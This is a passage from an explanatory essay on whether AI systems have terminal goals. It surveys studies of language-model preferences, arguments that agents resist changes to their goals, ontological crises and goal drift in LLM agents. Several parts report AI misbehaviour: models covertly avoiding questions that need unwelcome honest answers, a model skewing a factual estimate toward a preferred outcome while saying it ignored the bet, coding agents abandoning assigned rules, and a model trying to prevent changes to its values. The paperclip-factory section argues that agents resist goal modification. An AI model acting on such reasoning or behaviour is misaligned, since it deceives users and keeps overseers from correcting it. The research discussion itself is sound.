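To tell ends from means by looking inside a model, researchers would have to break the link between the two in its internal activity. For example, they could edit that activity so that the model represents a door as missing, then check whether it still seeks the key. This is difficult at present. Arghal and colleagues tried to change a model's move by replacing its activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time changed none of the moves in 456 attempts. Replacing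 all the layers at once always worked, but that is close to showing the model a different grid.

### Whether instrumental goals are a different kind of goal

In 2025 the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that instrumental and terminal goals differ in kind, not only in what they are for. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, he has still achieved his goal. But he has no cocoa powder, so he first has to get some, and if he melts the oven while doing that, he can't use it to bake the cake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, because he mustn't spoil anything else the cake requires.

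The limits are broader in a restaurant with several chefs. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant will leave clean plates for the other chefs and put the eggs back where they can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles what people want from a safe AI system, which would stay out of others' way and make its actions easy to follow.

The distinction between reward and value explains these limits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the baker can make a careful trip to the shop, which gets the cocoa 90% of the time, or a rushed one, which always gets the cocoa but ruins the oven half the time. If he wanted cocoa for its own sake, he should rush. If he wants a cake and has everything else, the careful trip gives him a 90% chance of one and the rushed trip only 50%. Cocoa therefore has value to him only if the oven works. A system that gets a reward simply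 for having cocoa loses this information, as the agent at the top of the ladder did.

Looking at what an agent will damage to get what it wants is another way to tell means from ends, but an unreliable one. A baker with two terminal goals, a cake and a tidy kitchen, would also be careful when buying cocoa. And some instrumental goals put hardly any limits on what the agent will damage. While the cake is baking, keeping the oven hot for ten more minutes is only a means, but the baker no longer cares what happens to any leftover eggs. The limits depend on how much else the agent still needs, so they look more like a difference of degree.

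An agent pursuing an instrumental goal also has reason to protect only what its larger plan needs. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. They answer that some things, such as money and empty counter space, are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that left these available to everyone would rarely get in anyone's way. That would work, but the chef's own plan gives him no reason to do it for strangers. If two restaurants want the same building, a chef who helps his colleagues still has good reason to outbid the other restaurant.

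Wentworth and Lorell go on to suggest building an AI system with only instrumental goals and no terminal goal. Taken literally, this is puzzling, because a goal of staying out of everyone's way that serves no further goal is itself a terminal goal. It may still be a good goal to have, but the system would need some way to settle conflicts. When two chefs want the last clean plate, it should go to the one whose use of it would most help the restaurant succeed. Without that goal, there would have to be another way to decide.

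They propose testing this, for example by training a system to work with many copies of itself on larger tasks and seeing whether it learns such limits. The keys and chests experiment gives some reason for caution, because the agent learned to collect more keys than it could use, even though keys were only a means in that training and it got no reward for having them.

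## What has been measured in current language models

Researchers have tried to measure language models' preferences among hundreds of possible outcomes, usually by making the models choose between two at a time. Many of these choices fit a utility function well. It is less clear whether the models act to bring about the outcomes they choose, which having a goal requires.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

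In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

Models sometimes change their answer when the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question repeatedly in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

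P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed number falls below z standard deviations above its mean. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Like the maximum entropy formula, this allows for mistakes.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the formula on comparisons left out of the fitting, because a formula with two numbers for each outcome can fit many answers after the fact. Its accuracy on these comparisons, called *held-out accuracy*, rose steadily with the size of the language model. Circular preferences also became rarer, and the largest models had them in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for an agent that answered every question by tossing a coin.

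Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. This held even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves, such as when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its individual candidates.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the better final state 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the better final state is worth 1 and the worse one 0, an agent that cares only about final states should value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

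So the rankings reflect which outcomes lead to which others. But a system that only described a typical person's preferences would produce the same pattern, because people value studying partly as a way to pass exams, and the description would include that.

In a further test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are still only stated preferences about hypothetical situations.

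Some of the rankings are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many separate choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a later experiment, describes mostly sensible rankings, with elephants above cockroaches, but they also place atheists and Muslims far above Christians. Probably no one trained the models to have such preferences on purpose, so it matters a good deal whether these preferences affect anything else the models do.

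### Making an outcome slightly better

A utility function that fits is easy to find, as Shah's example of the twitching robot showed. A stricter test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to outcomes that were not in the original list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After several rounds of checks, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. An invented example would be a ladder running from a law that protects a few trees to one that protects a whole forest.

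They compared each step 20 times with each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. If a model chooses step 4 over a statement half the time, it should choose step 5, which is better, over the same statement at least half the time. A ladder passes against a statement only if the model chooses the higher step at least as often as the lower one in all six moves up the ladder. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

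| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, and the middle-sized one did best with or without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and weaker model, passed 60% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The average over all 16 set-ups was 59.5%.

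The models could tell which of two steps on the same ladder was better, choosing the higher one in 97.3% of direct comparisons. So a model may prefer the forest law to some other outcome and a stronger forest law to the original, yet prefer the other outcome to the stronger law.

However, the test is strict enough that a model making a random error on one move in twelve would pass only (11/12)⁶ ≈ 59% of the time, almost exactly the average pass rate. A model that ignores the improvements altogether would always pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed very little from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

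Ajayi and colleagues also found that, for about 95% of ladders, a statement's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the choices have a pattern, but the pattern is rougher than their figures suggest, especially for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, on which people also disagree.

### Choices between investments

Economists have tested models against some of the conditions a utility function requires. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. With open models, they could read the scores behind the answers "A" and "B", so they knew how strong a preference was without asking repeatedly. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

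| What the test checks | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|
| The model answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
| It prefers a higher return with a lower risk | 1 for all |
| Its preference shifts gradually as an investment improves | 1 for all |
| It has no circular preferences | 0.857 to 1 |
| It treats two identical investments alike | 0 to 0.836 |
| A worse third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

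When both options were the same investment, many models strongly favoured one label, often the first. This bias costs nobody any money when the investments are identical, and Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove it from most of the other tests. The last row is more troubling, because a score of 0.5 means that adding an option nobody should want changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. The strength of the models' preferences was unstable, although their order was fairly stable.

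These tests cover less than a reader might expect from their names. "Completeness" here means only that the model gives a permitted answer, so a model with Thornley's preferential gaps could pass. The last test concerns what happens when options are added, and is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

All 12 models disliked risk, to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarise each attitude by a number β in the formula

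utility = return − β × (risk² + return²).

Suppose one investment has a return of 10 and a risk of 30, and a safer one has a return of 5 and a risk of 10. At β = 0.003, roughly the value for Qwen 3, the risky investment scores 7.0 and the safe one 4.6. At β = 0.011, the value for Ministral 3, they score −1.0 and 3.6, which reverses the choice. Someone who lets a model invest her savings is therefore also choosing its attitude to risk, probably without knowing it.

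Buchanan and Foster also changed that attitude by training Llama-3.1-8B towards two chosen values of β, and the model's later choices closely matched the targets. A fitted utility function may therefore describe an attitude that a little further training can replace.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required each of 20 models to perform whichever task it chose, so the choice mattered slightly more than a stated preference would.

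In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it, for instance 20 Roman numerals or 40. Three tasks were tedious (Roman numerals, alphabetical sorting and converting temperatures) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when both kinds required the same amount of text, so avoiding long answers can't alone explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models, though among the nine models that didn't reason before answering, this trend could be due to chance.

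In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, in which the model picks a different question instead of flattering the person who asks. Models also strongly preferred abstract, reflective questions of the kind they write about when left to themselves.

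The third experiment offered tasks from different occupations. Models tended to prefer technical and scientific work to real estate. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped the models after 300 tokens (fragments of words) without warning them.

Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences emerged without anyone training for them, because developers reward models for doing tedious work, not for avoiding it. They may be right, but models also learn from a lot of text in which people complain about tedious work, and the study had no models from before the final stages of training to compare.

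As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. The correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67 for questions. Without the models that strongly favoured options in one position, it weakened to −0.60, and for occupational tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from stronger models being less influenced by which option is labelled "A".

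This still leaves a disagreement with Ajayi and colleagues, who found no steady improvement with model size. They counted small ranking errors between neighbouring versions of one outcome, whereas the other two studies counted circular preferences among quite different options. A model can reliably rank a parrot below a human life and still rank slightly better and slightly worse laws inconsistently. Developers also often train small models on the output of larger ones, so size is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

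### How the question affects the answer

All these experiments force the model to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering "equal preference" or "depends". When asked to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have hidden these neutral answers and produced a complete ranking.

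Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's stated ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly.

When models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when neutral answers were allowed in the abstract questions only, probably because the remaining answers expressed stronger preferences. When neutral answers were allowed in both, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Many models then gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left too few firm choices for a reliable ranking.

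Changing the permitted answers can make the gap between what a model says and what it chooses look large or small. "Depends" is often a sensible reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy, and it doesn't imply indifference. But if a model gives that reply almost every time, a ranking obtained by forbidding it may result more from how the question was asked than from the model's priorities.

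Telling a model its own ranking before it faced the dilemmas didn't reliably make its choices fit that ranking, and often made the fit worse. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in strategic games, where preferences inferred from direct questions did not consistently explain how the models played.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address a different difficulty, which is that a choice depends on beliefs as well as wants. They ask the model for both its probabilities and its decision, then look for the utilities that best explain the decision given those probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that this method showed only moderate coherence.

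### Whether preferences carry over to work

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank entities to which someone might donate, then checked whether the rankings showed up in separate conversations. Two ways of asking produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The models' advice on where to donate matched their rankings even more closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more likely to refuse to give such advice when they ranked the entities low.

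The ranking had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and said that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear effect. The study found no sign of an effect on longer tasks that required tools.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. An outcome might be that 1,000 people from a certain country survive a terminal illness, or that 60 giant pandas do. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889, so by the usual standard these models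 had very coherent preferences.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Each piece of work had two prompts, identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

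Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better, by majority vote. They saw the texts in both orders but not the outcome on offer. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the text written when the preferred outcome was on offer was judged better in 51.2% of the comparisons that were not tied (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with the outcome making no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

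The judges could tell when work was better. The table shows the results of Zhou and Ackerman's other changes to the prompt.

| Prompt A | Prompt B | How often A's text won |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers a dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Stresses that the work matters and must be good | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
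| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% |
| Offers a preferred outcome | Is the plain prompt from the second row | 48.6% |

A plain request for effort made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. Essays became longer and better argued, and translations became more fluent. The last row rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best, since a request improved their work where a preferred outcome did not.

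Larger differences in utility had no larger effect, which suggests that the problem wasn't the size of the prizes. The models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated prize. Letting them reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either.

The models did write poorer texts when the outcome was harmful, so they didn't simply skip the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and left out cases where a model openly refused. The poorer texts may be a milder form of refusal. They don't show that each model was acting on its own ranking, since the harmful causes were the same for all of them.

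The main result has more than one possible explanation. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have doubted that a slightly better essay would win, and a person with such doubts wouldn't work harder either. Or the models may have preferences but keep them out of their work, like a translator who does the same work for every client, whatever she thinks of the client's cause. Zhou and Ackerman left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost.

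The experiment shows that, for these models and tasks, the fact that a model consistently ranks an outcome first does not mean it will work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that strange preferences found by pairwise questions are not necessarily a safety concern.

### Answers that change to suit an outcome

"Not necessarily" matters here because preferences can affect behaviour in other ways. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all the world's giraffes. The user said he had a bet with a friend, and money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it wasn't. In other versions, the outcomes were reversed. The user always asked for the most accurate figure.

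Most models gave somewhat different estimates depending on the rule. In one case, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions to get 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, where it stopped. It repeatedly wrote that it was ignoring the bet.

This looks much more like pursuing a goal than a ranking does. The model kept adjusting until it reached a target, and it moved the other way when the rule was reversed, which is the kind of change Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. But we can't tell whether the model itself wanted the good cause to get the money or thought the user wanted that. Qwen3.6, which was open about aiming for the good cause, gave the user's apparent wishes as one of its reasons.

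Betley and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in another experiment, in which friends who couldn't agree on a day out asked a model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5, for example, picked the activities it had said it liked far more often than chance would allow. To test whether the models were steering the friends towards what was good for them, Betley and colleagues also asked the models how good each activity would be for the user. In most cases the model's own preferences explained its picks better, but for Claude Opus 4.8 its ratings of the user's benefit did. The bias largely disappeared when the models had a coin-tossing tool.

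These results are consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's because the two tasks require different things of the model. In the bet, a single number decides where the money goes, so giving an estimate amounts to choosing between two outcomes. In the writing competition, the model has to produce a better text throughout, and the outcome depends on somebody else noticing.

In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Completing the transfer directly produced the result the model preferred, without depending on a judge or sponsor. This is the best evidence here that a preference can lead a model to work harder, but it comes from one small test that needs repeating.

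### Which of these a terminal goal requires

These experiments measure at least three dispositions: to rank outcomes consistently when asked, to choose one option over another when the choice takes effect, and to work towards an outcome when that takes effort. People can have any of these without the others. For example, a dog show judge ranks dogs she doesn't want to own. Someone made to choose between two chores may firmly prefer washing up and still not want to do it. A man can work for years to keep his children safe and have inconsistent preferences about pizza.

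A terminal goal is something an agent pursues, so having one requires a disposition to work towards an outcome. The agent need not work hard or respond to every incentive, especially if it doubts that its efforts will help, but it must do more than name the outcome when someone offers it. A ranking of outcomes can help predict what an agent would aim at if it had this disposition, and many of the alarming results in *Utility Engineering* are conditional in this way. For example, larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

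Coherence matters less than the amount of research on it suggests. An agent with one strong goal and many inconsistent lesser preferences would fail many of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders but could still pursue that goal very effectively. Conversely, the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study passed the usual test of coherence, but their preferences didn't lead them to write a better essay.

It is also unclear whose goal it would be. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts which tasks they will choose, even when different prompts change their preferences. According to MATS, a research training programme, a probe trained on the model's usual helpful character also predicts the choices of an evil character whose preferences tend to be the opposite. So something inside these models corresponds to preferring,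 but what they prefer depends on the character they are playing.

A model might work hard for an outcome only as a means to something else. In the money transfer, its aim could be to please the user or to finish what it had started. To find out, researchers could tell the model that the user no longer minds who gets the money, or that the recipient has already received it from someone else. A model whose terminal goal is for the recipient to have the money should keep trying in the first case and stop in the second.

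## Whether a terminal goal stays fixed

Tests like these rely on the model's goal staying the same while researchers change everything around it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems would keep their own goals the same by protecting their utility functions from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them.

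### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose an AI system will run a factory for the next 100 days, and can make 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 staples a day. Its only terminal goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. An engineer offers to give it the goal of making staples instead. If it accepts, there will be 100,000 more staples but none of the 100,000 paperclips it would otherwise have made. It would be satisfied with that result after the change, but it has to decide using its current goal, which gives staples no value. So it refuses, and a system with the goal of making staples would refuse a change to paperclips for the same reason.

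The system protects its goal only as a means to making more paperclips, and it needn't be attached to the goal or care about consistency. If there is a 10% chance that engineers will change the goal without asking, the system expects to lose 10,000 paperclips. It would rather give up nine days of production than accept that risk.

An agent can resist gaining a new goal as much as having its existing one replaced. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

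Bostrom points out that the argument applies only to final goals. If steel wire runs out, the paperclip-maker will readily drop the goal of buying it. He also thinks that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than survival does. Deleting the paperclip-maker and installing an equally good one in its place wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips made, but letting it survive as a staple-maker would.

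The argument has four premises.

1. The agent foresees the change and how it will affect what the agent does later.
2. Its goal concerns what happens after the change.
3. Its goal has a content of its own, such as paperclips, and doesn't refer to whatever the agent will want later.
4. It ranks its options by how well they serve the goal it has when it chooses.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the argument on the grounds that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Until the change, the paperclip-maker does everything its goal requires. Afterwards paperclips are no longer its goal, so making staples isn't a failure to pursue a goal it has. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but denies that rationality forbids giving it up.

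But accepting the engineer's offer is itself an act, and by accepting it the system turns down 100,000 paperclips while it still wants them. An expected utility maximiser wouldn't do that, so the objection works only against a weaker idea of rationality than the fourth premise describes. What rationality requires is also a separate question from what an AI system will do, as in the dispute between Thornley and Gustafsson about money pumps. An agent that chooses whatever yields the most paperclips will keep its goal whether or not giving it up would be irrational.

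### When the argument fails or reverses

Tarsney says only that a paperclip maximiser will protect its final goals "by default", and both Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate some offers the factory system might receive.

| Offer | Paperclips if it refuses | Paperclips if it accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make staples instead | 100,000 | 0 | Refuse |
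| Make half staples, or a rival will scrap the factory | 0 | 50,000 | Accept |
| Adopt keeping promises as a second terminal goal, and a supplier will deliver wire on credit | 100,000 | 150,000 | Accept |
| Make staples from tomorrow, when its goal concerns only today's paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent |

The second offer is like one of Omohundro's cases, in which defeated military systems accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. The third is based on Bostrom's point about commitments. Suppose the wire is enough for 80,000 paperclips and the system will later have to pay the equivalent of 30,000. A system that wants only paperclips would take the wire and not pay if it could, so a supplier who can inspect its goals won't deliver. The system therefore gains by changing its goals so that it really cares about paying.

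In both bargains the system still judges the change by its present goal, so the reasoning still holds even though the conclusion doesn't. The same is true of another of Bostrom's cases, in which an agent deletes part of its utility function because that part takes up memory and will rarely matter. The bargain about promises works only if the supplier can check what the system wants, which research on inferring goals suggests will be difficult.

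The second premise doesn't hold for the fourth offer. A system that cares only about today's output wouldn't give up a single paperclip to control what it wants tomorrow, though it would resist a change to its goal that took effect at noon today. So limiting a goal to the present task removes the reason to protect it after the task ends, but the system still has a reason to protect it during the task, which can be long.

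The third premise fails if the system's terminal goal is to make whatever its owner wants at the time. When the owner switches from paperclips to staples, only an instrumental goal changes, so the system has no objection. But it still has a reason to preserve its deference to the owner, and so to resist a change that would make it stop listening to them.

A stranger goal is for the agent's *own* future wishes to come true. If that is all it wants, it should change those wishes to something easy. It should want staples if it can make them faster than paperclips or, better still, whatever is going to happen anyway. Such a goal gives the agent a reason to replace its other goals rather than keep them. Bostrom mentions a more appealing case, an agent whose final goals include becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

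Finally, an agent may have no way to represent its own goal. A chess program that searches through possible moves has a goal on most accounts, but its search covers only positions on the board. It therefore can't foresee that someone will reprogram it to lose, and it will do nothing to prevent this. Omohundro's chess robot differs in having a model of the world that includes itself, rather than a stronger desire to win. This exception offers little reassurance about language models, because they can discuss their own instructions and training.

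### Choosing a new end

People seem less careful to preserve their final goals than the paperclip-maker is. Bostrom suggests this is often because we don't know exactly what our final goals are, but he also notes that we sometimes change them willingly. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) explains how choosing a terminal goal can be rational. A teenager called Kate doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, after Socrates' comparison of teaching to midwifery. A maieutic end is one that a person achieves by acquiring other ends.

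Schmidtz argues that the reason for choosing an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it. He is answering the objection that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, then surgery is only a means for her. He compares her with someone who becomes a surgeon for the prestige, and who has no reason to carry on if she stops caring about prestige. Kate achieved her teenage goal once she had settled on surgery, but she still wants to operate. Schmidtz also uses himself as an example. Learning to love writing helped him get a job at a research university, and he thinks he could still want to write after retiring.

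Schmidtz says that whether people's reasons do change in this way is a question for psychology, but it would be surprising if they never did. He adds that we don't choose all our ends. Most of us find that we want to survive and to be good at what we do, and we can use these fairly stable ends to judge the ones we might adopt. Richardson (1994) also argues that we can reason about final ends, and *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes making a vague end more specific in whatever way best fits one's other ends. A surgeon who also wants to be a good parent might use this method to decide which hours she is willing to work.

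This is consistent with the argument for keeping one's goals, because Kate already wanted a new final end, so gaining one served her existing goals. The paperclip-maker has no such desire. It is unclear whether a trained AI system would be more like Kate or the paperclip-maker, but a system with many vague and conflicting goals, like most people's, would gain more from new ones.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

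Even an agent determined to keep its goal may stop knowing what the goal means when its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms. Its old utility function assigns no value to any state of the new model, so the agent can't use it to decide what to do. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an *ontology* is the set of things and states in an agent's model.

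His solution is to translate the goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc translates each cell in the new model into the cell or cells in the old model that it best corresponds to, and translates old cells into new ones in the same way. With a good pair of translations, each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions. For example, if we translate a new cell into the old model, work out what a step to the left would do there, and translate the result back, it should match the new model's own prediction for that step. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches and has a program search for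 translations that make the total small.

The second column of the table shows the best translation from ten searches. The third column gives the translated utilities for de Blanc's agent, and the last column gives them for an agent that wanted to stand in the third of the four cells.

| New cell | Old cell | Goal: the right end | Goal: the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
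| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other agent ends up in the fourth cell, because the third cell mattered in the old model for being next to the right end. Someone might reasonably object that it should have stayed in the third cell.

In the old corridor, "the right end" and "the fourth cell from the left" were the same place. Nothing the agent did there could have shown which it wanted, and perhaps there was no fact about which it wanted. This is like Alice's vegetables, except that here a discovery separates the two goals and the agent itself has to choose between them. The argument for keeping one's goal doesn't help it choose, because either translation could arguably count as the goal it had before.

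A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world and not about a signal, which the agent may learn to manipulate. But he calls his own method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions don't change, and it takes too much computation for large models.

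### Goal drift in language model agents

Current language model agents can lose track of a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals. The models then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards the other goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund about low returns, but nobody told them to change their goal.

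Arike and colleagues measured *goal drift* as the drop in the share of its budget that a model put into the right stocks under this pressure. A model that invested 80% in them without the pressure and 60% under it had a drift of 0.2. The researchers tested four models over 30 rounds of trading. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt added that this was the model's one and only goal.

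In a second experiment, the models had to pursue profit as a means until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already had. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

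The models may have drifted because they were imitating their own earlier behaviour, rather than because profit had turned from a means into an end, as the keys did in Langosco and colleagues' mazes. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long meaningless message, most models drifted much less, so text length wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

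Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift under pressure alone. They then let each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several models that had been reliable on their own continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models did recover from the earlier drift in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients first.

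Menon and colleagues also tried changing the goal openly. After the models had spent 15 rounds maximising profits, the researchers edited the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason before answering consistently went on maximising profits. Habit is a better explanation for this than goal protection. The models had no chance to foresee or prevent the change, and may not have noticed it, so Omohundro's argument doesn't explain what they did.

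*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that a single drift score combines. The goal may be missing from the text the model is working from, or it may still be there but the model loses track of which object it is about. A fund manager told to sell shares in a certain oil company might forget the instruction, or might remember it and sell the wrong company's shares. Neither mistake requires a change in what the manager ultimately wants.

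A third possibility is that the model has preferences from training that are stronger than the prompt. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row, along with a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, the rule might be to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

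With such comments present, GPT-5 mini broke the time-saving rule increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it rarely broke the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule that required exporting personal data without anonymising it, but they kept to the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, drifting away from privacy.

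If GPT-5 mini's goal was to follow the rule, that goal drifted. But it may also have cared about security all along, and the comments may have given it more reason to act on this, in which case the change in behaviour is evidence of a stable preference. Following the prompt was probably never a goal that these models pursued no matter what, so drift from a prompt is weak evidence about whether their terminal goals change, if they have any. Arike and colleagues make a similar point about their study, which covers only goals from prompts. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values although no prompt had told it to.

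### A consistent wrong aim or inconsistency

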